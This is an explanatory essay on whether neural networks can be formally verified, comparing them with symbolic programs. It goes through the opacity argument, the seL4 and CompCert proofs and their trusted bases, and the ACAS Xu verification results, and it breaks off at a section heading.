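# Neural Networks, Symbolic Programs and Provable Behaviour

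## The argument that neural networks resist proof

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the desired ones. A symbolic program is the older kind of software, which people write in a language whose expressions each have a defined meaning, such as a programming language, a formal logic or if-then rules. Chatbots and image recognition run on neural networks, while compilers, railway controls and pacemakers mostly run on symbolic programs.

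Engineers can prove things about some symbolic programs in the same sense that a mathematician proves a theorem. According to an argument that goes back at least to the 1990s, they cannot do this for neural networks, because a network's behaviour depends on a mass of numbers with no visible organisation, so there is no structure on which to base a proof. Safety engineers have used the argument to explain why networks should give advice but not make decisions, and some AI researchers have used it to recommend building AI without neural networks.

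### What a network computes

The basic unit of a network takes some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with one more constant $b$ (which also counts as a weight here). It then passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

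$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A layer is a row of such units that all read the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If the matrix $W_k$ holds the weights of layer $k$ and the vector $b_k$ holds its constants, a network with two hidden layers and a plain weighted sum at the end is

$$f(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2)+b_3.$$

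The networks behind chatbots also contain other operations and billions of weights, but every step is just as explicit. The designers choose the number and arrangement of the layers, and training determines nearly everything else.

Here is a network small enough to read, with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

The network's input weights are both 1, its hidden units have biases of 0 and −1, and its output weights are 1 and −1. Most people would need a minute to work out from these six numbers alone what the function is for. A programmer would write the same function as a rule: if $x$ is below 0, return 0; if $x$ is above 1, return 1; otherwise return $x$.

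### What a proof adds to testing

Suppose the output of this small network opens a valve, and any value above 1 bursts a pipe. An engineer wants to know that $0 \le f(x) \le 1$ for every $x$, but testing a thousand values of $x$ would show this only for those values. The bound is a general property, meaning a statement about every input in a described set. The precise mathematical statement of the property to be proved is called the specification.

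The proof covers infinitely many inputs with three cases. If $x \le 0$, both hidden units output zero and $f(x) = 0$. If $0 < x \le 1$, only the first unit is active and $f(x) = x$. If $x > 1$, both are active and $f(x) = x - (x-1) = 1$.

Testing is weakest where failures are rare. In the 1990s Intel sold a processor whose division circuit gave wrong answers for a few unusual pairs of numbers. The mistake cost the company $500 million, and Luke Muehlhauser cites it in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 summary of common opinion on the subject, as a reason formal verification became well known among hardware makers. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.)

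For anything larger than the valve example, people use a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given system. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case it accepts. A verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless. A verifier that runs the network on every possible input is both sound and complete, since a digital computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel has about $10^{1888}$ versions, far too many to check in practice.

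### Three premises and a conclusion

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from its various statements, it runs:

1. The weights are the only description of a network's behaviour, and they have no organisation a proof could use.
2. Without such organisation, a proof of a general property must go through too many cases to be feasible.
3. Symbolic programs do have organisation that a short, inspectable proof can follow.

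Conclusion: a neural component cannot support a provable general property.

The valve network illustrates premise 2. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, and each pattern of active and inactive units reduces the whole network to a different linear formula. The valve network's two units allow four patterns, of which three occur. A hundred units allow up to $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. Most of those patterns may never occur, but a prover has to show that a pattern cannot occur before skipping it.

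Organisation helps because it lets the prover check a system's components separately. Suppose a program has twenty components, each of which can behave in ten ways. If one statement about each component is enough to establish the property of the whole, the prover checks 200 cases. If the components affect one another so thoroughly that only their joint behaviour matters, the prover must check $10^{20}$. Under premise 1, networks lack components that can be checked separately, while under premise 3, programs have them.

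The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, if it follows at all. Premise 3 supports the advice that usually comes with the conclusion, which is to use symbolic programs instead. Somebody who thinks that very large programs are as hopeless as networks can accept the conclusion and ignore the advice.

### Where the argument comes from

The early statements of this argument, several of which Muehlhauser collected, come from people who had to certify equipment. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that a network's intelligence is held in numeric weights, connections and transfer functions, and that developers learn little about why it produced a result by inspecting these. Kurd, in 2005, described behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer", and inferred that it is often not feasible to understand and predict the network completely. Nusser came closest to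 the full argument in 2009, writing that experts distrust networks even when these are very accurate on the available data, because it is "not feasible to prove" good performance on all possible combinations of inputs. Nusser added that rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well.

Kurd's quoted complaint came from work that also looked for solutions. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly started from the safety case, the document in which a manufacturer argues that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British defence standards of the time divided the arguments in a safety case into those from testing and those from analysis. Engineers could argue for a network's safety from testing but not from analysis, so industry confined networks to advisory roles. Kurd and Kelly blamed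 "typical monolithic neural networks" and looked for designs in which individual parameters would correspond to something an engineer could describe. They also considered monitors and bounds on a network's output.

They went on to build such designs. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied a network that represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules (if-then rules whose conditions can hold to a degree) and must respect safety constraints. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), they claimed that such a constrained network permits analytical arguments for certification while keeping valuable performance. So researchers who are often cited in support of premise 1 thought it true only of typical networks, and thought an engineer could design around the problem.

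Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the contrast with symbolic methods by imagining a bank whose machine-learning system turns out to reject black applicants for mortgages. If the system is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them), an auditor may discover that it relies on the applicants' addresses. Their example concerns explaining past decisions, not proving a theorem about all future ones, though people often cite the two together. In its post, MIRI adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network, and leaves open whether 100,000 logical rules would be readable.

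An older passage in the same collection is hard to reconcile with premise 3, which groups code with logic. In 1988 Galliers, an early advocate of logic, praised it because its axioms have a precise meaning and can be examined. Galliers contrasted logic with ordinary computer code, in which, on this account, the important properties are implicit in the entire system and nobody can isolate the effect of any one part. Later writers described neural networks in almost the same words.

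The best-known recent version of the argument is Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". It comes from a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, which he published in June 2022 and which is now on MIRI's site as *AGI Ruin*. In one item, he complains that nobody knows what goes on inside these matrices of floating-point numbers. He worried that nobody could tell if a system was planning to kill people, so he was asking for much less than a proof.

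The phrase caught on, and in 2023 a reply titled *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* appeared on the forum LessWrong. It argues that neural networks are hard to read because of what they have learnt. On this view, a model that predicts text about everything people write about must somehow encode an understanding of all those subjects, and any other kind of model that predicted equally well would be about as hard to read. As evidence that matrices themselves are not the obstacle, the post lists small networks that researchers had fully reverse-engineered, and an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It acknowledges that researchers had not analysed the vast majority of the weights in models like GPT-4 in this way. A later comment on the post cites Anthropic's extraction of interpretable features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, published in 2024, as further support.

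If the reply is right, premise 3 holds only for programs that do modest jobs, and the comparison between networks and programs is unfair. But the reply is a prediction about systems that nobody has built. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* also saw a tension in it, since interpreting a network means turning it into something more abstract and formal. If that is possible, a symbolic version of the network exists, and it makes sense to wish that people had built that version directly. The commenter has a point about proof. A proof can handle an enormous program if the program divides into pieces with defined meanings, so size alone would not make programs as hard to prove things about as networks.

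### What is missing when every weight is readable

"Inscrutable" and "black box" are odd words for an object whose every number anyone with the file can print out. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, observes that people call networks opaque without much clarity about where the opacity comes from. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, offers a vocabulary that helps. Functional transparency, in her terms, is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. (Her example of the last is a balloon-borne telescope. Cosmic rays flip bits in its electronics, and no amount of reading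 the code would reveal it.)

Given a trained network's weights and an image, a patient person could compute the response of every unit in turn and arrive at the network's classification. Creel grants that in this sense, at least for smaller networks, one can know how the code realises the algorithm. But the network still lacks functional transparency. She distinguishes the training algorithm, which people wrote and understand, from the algorithm that training produces, which nobody wrote and which people can't know just from knowing the training algorithm.

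Somebody can push $x = 0.4$ through the valve network's six weights, get 0.4, do the same for fifty other values, and never notice that the network clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. A person who has that functional description can prove the safety property in one line. Creel makes a more general objection to definitions of transparency that require only that a human could step through a calculation. Following one path from one input to one output does not make the whole system transparent, and because the possible inputs are unlimited, predicting the system's behaviour takes a model of how it treats inputs in general. Tracing a single path falls short of that model in roughly the way a test falls short of a proof.

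Creel's categories do not divide networks from programs, however. Large climate models are ordinary code, but their developers have added sub-models over the years, along with local fixes that make the model run but have no theoretical motivation. As a result, nobody can say with confidence which algorithm the model carries out. Creel also describes two standard cosmology packages whose coding errors went unnoticed until scientists compared their outputs, even though every line had a defined meaning. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for well-maintained programs, but much less so for programs in general.

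There is also a gap between premises 1 and 2, which Creel's terms make easier to see. Functional transparency is a matter of human understanding, which a verifier does not need. It can check cases that no human understands, as long as there are not too many. So even if people learn nothing from looking at weights, that does not show that a proof must be long. To support that conclusion, premise 1 has to mean that the weights contain no organisation that any prover, human or mechanical, could exploit. Rodvold, Kurd and Nusser reported engineers' experience of reading weights, which is poor evidence for this stronger claim.

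### Impossible, or only infeasible

The argument has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, it is impossible in principle to prove a general property of a neural network. On the weak reading, such proofs may exist, but nobody can find them for networks large enough to be useful.

The strong reading is false as a claim about networks in general, as the three cases of the valve example show. Exhaustive checking also refutes it for any fixed network of the layered kind described above on a digital computer, provided there is a written specification that a machine can check for each input. Most of the people usually quoted for the argument never asserted the strong reading. Nusser wrote "not feasible" and Kurd wrote "often not feasible". Yudkowsky states that he is not claiming impossibility in principle and is not asking for "provable" alignment.

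Eerke Boiten spent twenty years in formal methods, the field that applies mathematics and logic to the correctness of systems. In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, published at the end of 2024, he argues that engineers' tools for managing complexity do not apply to large neural networks "for foundational reasons", because the networks lack compositionality. A system is compositional if one can understand it from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Engineers can then verify each part separately and rely on the result without looking inside again. Boiten argues that a large network has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what it does, and that the entire system takes part in every computation. Engineers therefore cannot verify it part by part, or sensibly measure how much of it a set of tests has covered. Many current systems also add randomness, so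 a correct answer on a test does not guarantee a correct answer the next time.

Boiten's argument is the best defence of premises 1 and 2 in the literature considered here, because it explains why disorder should make proofs long. But it does not show that proof is impossible. If Boiten is right, provers lose their usual way of dividing up the work and have to treat the network as a whole. How much harder this makes proof depends on the size of the network, the property in question and the quality of the verifier, all of which people can measure and some of which they can improve. Boiten would welcome compositional approaches to neural networks, though he expects them to be hard, and he accepts current networks as components of larger systems where something else can reliably detect and manage their errors.

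That leaves the weak reading, which could be wrong in several ways. The weights may have structure that a prover can find and use. Designers may build a network so that the property holds whatever values training gives the weights, which is close to what Kurd and Kelly attempted. Or the proof may apply to another part of the system. For example, Steffen and Steffen (2025) propose verifying the code that a language model writes but not the model itself, on the grounds that nobody verifies human programmers either.

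## What makes theorems about ordinary software possible

Premise 3 credits symbolic programs with an organisation that a short, inspectable proof can follow. A program of a few lines is enough to see what that organisation consists of. This one takes a list `a` of `n` whole numbers, where `n` is at least 1, and returns the largest:

```
best = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > best:
        best = a[i]
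    i = i + 1
return best
```

Programmers count from zero, so `a[0]` is the first number. The specification requires that the returned value be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it.

### A loop and its invariant

Suppose the list has 101 numbers. The program makes 100 comparisons, and each can go either way, so there are $2^{100}$ paths through the code, all of which can occur. A network with a hundred ReLU units has at most that many activation patterns. By number of cases alone, the program is at least as hard to verify as the network.

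The proof avoids the cases with an invariant, which is a statement that holds every time the program arrives at the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that the stored value is in the part of the list already read, and that no number read so far exceeds it:

$$\text{best} \in \{a_0,\dots,a_{i-1}\} \quad\text{and}\quad a_j \le \text{best} \ \text{ for every } j < i.$$

At the start the program has read one number and stored it, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds after $i$ numbers, and the program reads $a_i$. If $a_i$ is larger than the stored value, the program stores $a_i$ instead. The new value is one of the numbers read, and it is larger than all the earlier ones because none of them exceeded the old value. If $a_i$ is not larger, the program keeps the old value, which is still one of the numbers read and no smaller than any of them. Either way the invariant holds after $i+1$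 numbers. Since $i$ goes up by one each time round, the loop eventually stops with $i = n$, and the invariant is then the same statement as the specification.

That is a proof by induction, and it is the same length for a list of three numbers as for a list of three billion. It works because one short statement about one variable captures everything that matters about the program's past, so the prover never has to consider the $2^{100}$ paths separately.

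Several ordinary features of the code made this possible. The name `best` refers to the same thing throughout and has a single job. The loop applies the same instructions to every element, so one argument covers them all. The proof also depends on the type of the data. If the list could contain the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"), which compares as neither larger nor smaller than anything, the program would give a wrong result for a list starting with NaN, and the proof's step from "not larger" to "smaller or equal" would fail. The proof also assumes that no other program changes the list while the loop is running. Anyone who puts the loop inside a larger program can rely on the two-part specification without considering the loop's code, which is the main benefit of dividing programs into modules.

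The invariant does not appear in the code. Somebody had to think of it, although whoever wrote the loop probably had something like it in mind. A network trained to find a maximum has no author who could supply an invariant.

### An operating system kernel with a proof

Two projects from the 2000s tried the same approach on software that does real work. One produced seL4, a microkernel. An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine, and designers of microkernels try to keep it as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code always follows a specification of what the kernel should do. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, the notation closest to the processor's own instructions. The proof has 200,000 lines,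 including its libraries. The team wrote it with Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. At the top level, for example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. The middle level fixes a rule for choosing, based on priorities and taking turns, and the C code implements that rule with queues and pointers. The team proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the level above allows. They defined a relation $R$ between the states of a detailed machine and those of a more abstract one, and proved that every step preserves it, so $R$ serves as the invariant, as in the loop argument. If $s$ and $\sigma$ are related, and the detailed machine can go from $s$ to $s'$, then the abstract machine can go from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$ that is related to $s'$.

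More than 150 further invariants support that main argument, and one group of them concerns memory. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the objects inside. Searching the entire memory would be slow, so the kernel uses a tree of capabilities, which are tokens that give access to objects. A simple pointer comparison shows whether the block's own capability has any descendants. This check is enough because the team proved that every object in use has a capability, and that a capability for an object inside the block must descend from the block's capability. So if there are no descendants, the block contains no objects in use. Another invariant, that every reference can be traced back from the object it points to, rules out stray references from elsewhere.

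Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that making a kernel radically smaller leaves its parts highly dependent on one another. The proof proceeds function by function, but the team had to show that no function anywhere in the kernel breaks an invariant. This matters for Boiten's complaint that neural networks lack compositionality, because it shows that software with fairly interdependent parts can still allow a proof, provided somebody can find statements that all the parts preserve.

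The team also designed the kernel so that they could prove things about it. They moved device drivers out of the kernel and kept interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points, since an interrupt in the middle of an operation can expose a half-finished data structure. They banned several features of C, including jumps to arbitrary labels and calls through function pointers. When a proof became awkward, they could change the code. The first stage of the proof, which connected the top two levels, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the middle one. Roughly half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier.

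Before verification of the kernel's C code began in earnest, people had already found 16 defects by using the kernel and working on a port to another processor. Verification then uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or missed updates, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The code had named variables and a precise meaning throughout, but the competent people who had read it could not tell from reading alone whether it was correct.

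### What the proofs cost

Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 were specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, still more than twice the work of writing the code.

Changes to the kernel require a lot of proof work when they disturb the invariants. The team took a day to add a system call that bundled a sequence of existing ones, and less than a week to repair the proof. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke several assumptions about capabilities, and required about a person-year of new proof.

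A proof of two hundred thousand lines is also hard to describe as short or inspectable. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. It is short only in comparison with the number of states a kernel can be in. People can inspect the specification and the list of assumptions, while a machine checks the steps of the proof. Premise 3 should therefore require a proof that a machine can check and people can feasibly construct. That amendment helps networks as well, because a proof about a network need not be readable either.

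The other project, CompCert, was cheaper. CompCert is a compiler, which translates C into instructions for a processor. In 2009 Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. If $S$ is the source program, $C$ the compiled one and $B$ any behaviour other than an error such as reading outside an array, the theorem is

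$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \ \text{ and } \ S \Downarrow B \ \Longrightarrow\ C \Downarrow B,$$

where $S \Downarrow B$ means that running $S$ produces $B$. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this, so people still have to test whether CompCert is useful.

The development took 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and about 3 person-years of work. About 14% of the lines define the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the meanings of the languages, and the other 76% are proof. Leroy (2011) reports in *Verifying a compiler* that the totals had risen to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years by 2011.

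Compilers suit this kind of work because they already consist of stages. CompCert has 14, linked by 8 intermediate languages, and Leroy proved each stage separately. If two consecutive stages each preserve a program's behaviour, so does their combination. CompCert is also practical, since its compiled code ran on average only 12% slower than the output of GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level.

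Even in CompCert, Leroy found one piece of symbolic code difficult to prove correct, a known heuristic for assigning values to registers. Registers are a processor's few fast storage slots for values in use, and the compiler must never put two values in the same register while the program needs both. Leroy left the heuristic unverified and wrote a checker, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects what an untrusted component produces. The checker looks for conflicts in the finished assignment, and compilation stops if it finds one, so Leroy had to prove only the checker correct.

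### What the theorems left out

No proof covers everything that a running system depends on. In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler were correct, along with the code that starts the kernel up. Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. Leroy listed four things that users of CompCert still had to trust:

- the formal definitions of C and of the processor's language
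- the unverified parts, such as the parser that reads the source file
- the software that turned CompCert itself into a runnable program
- Coq

A theorem's trusted base is everything, apart from the proof, that must be correct for the theorem to be true of the system people actually run.

Testers later found mistakes in exactly these places. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe a tool that writes random C programs, translates each one with several compilers and compares the results. If two translations of a program print different answers, at least one compiler has made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

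CompCert was no exception. Six of its wrong translations came from the unverified code at the front of the compiler. In one, CompCert evaluated the comparison $-1 \le 1$ as false, because it had lost track of the fact that the numbers could be negative. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real one was different. (The assembler, a later tool in the chain, rejected the faulty output, so these two did no silent harm.)

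Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, although many of the bugs they found in other compilers were in that part. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find a wrong translation. Their tool was designed to stress the middle of a compiler, so this is good evidence that the theorem made a practical difference. It is little evidence about floating-point arithmetic or text strings, which the tool did not generate. The developer of CompCert responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to some of the unverified code that had failed.

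The seL4 researchers also reduced their trusted base. Their 2009 theorem was about the kernel's C code, so they had to trust GCC, one of the compilers in which testers kept finding bugs, to translate it correctly. By 2014 Klein and colleagues had reported a proof that the kernel's machine code matches its C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They still had to trust the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and the team had kept them up to date with a changing kernel for almost a decade. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists later extensions to more processors and features.

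A theorem about a neural network would also have a trusted base, including the software and chips that carry out the network's arithmetic, so its guarantee would be incomplete, as it is for ordinary software. The important difference is that the kernel and the compiler have theorems about what they do in every case their specifications cover.

### Symbols without organisation

Every neural network is already a symbolic program in a trivial sense. An engineer can write out its layers in C, with one constant for each weight, and every line has a defined meaning. Proving something about this program is as hard as proving it about the network, because the two compute the same function in the same way.

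Rewriting the network as a decision tree doesn't help much either. The tree can test whether each ReLU unit is active, one at a time, and end each branch with the linear formula for that pattern of active units. For the valve network this produces the readable three-case rule, but for a network with a hundred units the tree may need up to $2^{100}$ branches. People usually consider decision trees transparent, but they are thinking of small ones.

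Short programs can also be hard to prove things about. One four-line program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this always ends, though the question, known as the Collatz conjecture, has occupied mathematicians for decades. Rice's theorem, a result about programs in general, rules out any method that would settle all such questions. The loop that finds a maximum looks as simple as the Collatz loop, but it can be proved correct because people know a suitable invariant for it.

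This suggests that Muehlhauser's question in the MIRI post, whether anybody could read 100,000 logical rules, hardly matters for a proof. If every rule on its own preserves the same property, a machine can do the 100,000 small checks overnight. But if the rules interfere with one another, the cases multiply, as they did for the program with twenty components.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that the task makes a system hard to understand, whatever the system is made of. Its example is networks trained on images, which develop detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces, because images are made up of these things. Language can describe an even wider range of things.

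A forum exchange about building AI from logic or ordinary code made a similar point by counting unlabelled parameters, the parts of a system that have no name a person would understand. One participant compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to a classifier in 5 million lines of Python that uses a million nonsense names, and thought the Python would be only slightly easier to understand. A system that learns its own logical rules would have the same problem, since it would fill up with statements that entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483. People would have written the learning procedure and could prove things about it, but they also write the code that trains neural networks, and in both cases the difficulty is in what the system has learnt.

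The other side replied that Python is a discrete structure, so proofs about it are easier and tools can rewrite it into a clearer form without changing what it does. That is plausible for Python that somebody has organised, but it is mostly a hope for five million lines with nonsense names, because each of the methods behind seL4 and CompCert began with people who knew what each part of the program was for.

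The argument from the task seems right about systems that have to know a great deal about the world. It would be surprising if a complete symbolic description of everything people write about were simple. But the argument doesn't show that the neural form makes no difference, because it compares systems only on enormous tasks. A kernel, which allocates memory and processor time, and a compiler, which translates one defined language into another, have much narrower tasks than modelling all human text. Their designers could write down what counts as success and keep the program small enough to prove correct. Much of the software that people's safety depends on is also modest in size and has a stated purpose.

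Simple tasks also allow a fairer comparison. Finding the largest number in a list is as simple for a network as for a loop, so the task's difficulty cannot explain why the loop comes with a two-case proof and a trained network doesn't. The difference comes from how each was made. A programmer chose the loop's steps for a reason, and that reason is most of the proof. Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers are good, but it need not produce a statement that a prover could use.

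Premise 3 is true of software that people design together with its proof, but not of symbolic programs as a class. Old climate models, learned rule bases and the Collatz loop are all symbolic, and nobody knows how to give them a theorem like seL4's. Even for software designed with its proof, the proof at present takes several times the labour of writing the code, though AI systems able to write proofs may reduce that. Using symbolic programs instead of networks is good advice only where somebody can say what the program should do and is free to redesign it when they cannot complete the proof.

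## Which properties can be stated precisely enough to prove

The people who verified seL4 and CompCert could define success before they proved anything. The guarantees people want from neural networks range from "this picture keeps its label if the light changes slightly" to "this chatbot is honest". Some of these are easy to write as formulas, but there is no agreed way to begin formalising others.

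### Five kinds of guarantee

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one given input $x$. If $N(x)$ is the network's answer, the network is robust at $x$ up to a distance $\delta$ when

$$N(x') = N(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

The expression $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input number, so for a photograph $\delta$ limits how much each pixel's brightness may change. The definition does not take into account what the photograph shows, so a network that labels every image "cat" is locally robust everywhere. Wing (2020) points out in *Trustworthy AI* that the changes a system should ignore also depend on its task. A system that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but a system that inspects new cars in a factory should not.

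A property over an input region covers a whole set $X$ that somebody has described:

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The valve network's bound is an example, with all numbers as $X$ and the range from 0 to 1 as $Y$.

Some networks are controllers, whose outputs affect their own later inputs. Let $s_t$ be the state of the controller's surroundings at step $t$, and let $F$ give the next state once the controller has acted. An engineer then wants the system to stay out of a set $U$ of unsafe states:

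$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, N(s_t)), \qquad s_t \notin U \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every starting state } s_0.$$

For a drone in a warehouse, $U$ might contain every position within a metre of a shelf. A proof needs a formula $F$ for the drone's flight as well as one for the network.

Average performance is a statement about a distribution $D$ of inputs. If $y(x)$ is the right answer for $x$, the property is

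$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,N(x) \neq y(x)\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

A post office might want its network to misread at most one handwritten postcode in a thousand. The post office can estimate the error rate without defining a handwritten 7, because people can label a sample of envelopes. It must still specify which envelopes the network will receive. Wing notes that it would make no sense to require the property for every possible data distribution, because people build a network for real-world data, and she asks how anyone can come to trust the description of that data.

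Honesty has no agreed formal definition. Requiring every answer to be true would count innocent mistakes as lies, and it would need a definition of truth for every sentence in English. Requiring every answer to match what the system believes avoids the first problem, but it needs a definition of what a network believes.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It gives one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means do nothing.

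The designers had worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks score each piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

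Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove ten region properties of these networks with a new verifier. It accepts properties that are linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, a category that, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), includes many of the properties people care about. Property 3 deals with an intruder straight ahead and coming closer. With the distance $\rho$ in feet, the angles $\theta$ (to the intruder) and $\psi$ (its relative heading) in radians, and speeds in feet per second, the region is

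$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

and the requirement is that "clear of conflict" should not have the lowest score. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks on which they tried it. (It used rounded arithmetic, which they admit does not guarantee soundness.) The region contains infinitely many inputs, so at this size a trained network can have a provable general property.

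Their other results were more mixed. Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, but the verifier timed out on four. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score in the same situations. They found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but these were judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the specification was dropped and the networks were kept. Property 8 also failed, but there the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues treated the failure as a fault to fix by retraining. The verifier only checks a network against the formula it is given, so its result doesn't show whether a violation is a fault in the network or in the specification.

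Property 3 falls far short of guaranteeing safety. At the speeds it covers, two aircraft flying head-on from 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass dangerously close whatever the network advises.

### What happened when the aircraft were in the loop

Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each piece of advice exactly and at once. A state is unsafe if the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They asked whether any flight that begins with the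 intruder out of range, more than 60,760 feet away, can end in an unsafe state.

They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, divided the unsafe states into about 1.27 million pieces and worked backwards from each piece to the states that could have led to it. Within a minute they usually had a flight that ended in a near miss, and when they replayed such flights with the original networks and no rounding, the near misses still happened. In one, a slow aircraft receives advice to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. Another is more worrying. The aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks' advice turns it back into that path, so the system causes a near miss that would not have happened without it. (The networks compress an early prototype, so this is not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.)

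The usual evaluation would have been unlikely to reveal this. Developers simulate many encounters and compare the number of near misses with and without the system. This measures average performance, so a system can do well and still cause particular collisions. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, and each batch contained about 17 near misses. When the relative altitude was changing, a hundred batches contained about seven in total. In every simulated near miss, the aircraft following the system's advice flew slower than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found a near miss in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

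They also proved that no flight in their model ends in a near miss if the aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof involved checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. However, it applies only to a modified controller that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks, not to the original. Because the method runs the networks without examining their weights, it would work on networks of any size, provided they have few inputs.

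Why did theorems like property 3 give so little protection? For a whole flight, an engineer needs something like the invariant of the loop that finds a maximum. That would be a set $J$ of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves:

$$s \in J \;\Longrightarrow\; F(s, N(s)) \in J.$$

None of the ten properties has this form. A network could satisfy property 3 by alternating "weak left" with "weak right" every second, even though the aircraft would then fly almost straight at the intruder. Region properties are still useful for proving the implication, but someone must first choose $J$ and then show that every output the properties allow will keep the aircraft inside it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on verifying image networks, still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign that the technique could handle real-world networks. That is a reasonable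 claim about which networks a verifier can handle, but it has little bearing on whether the aircraft collide.

### Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

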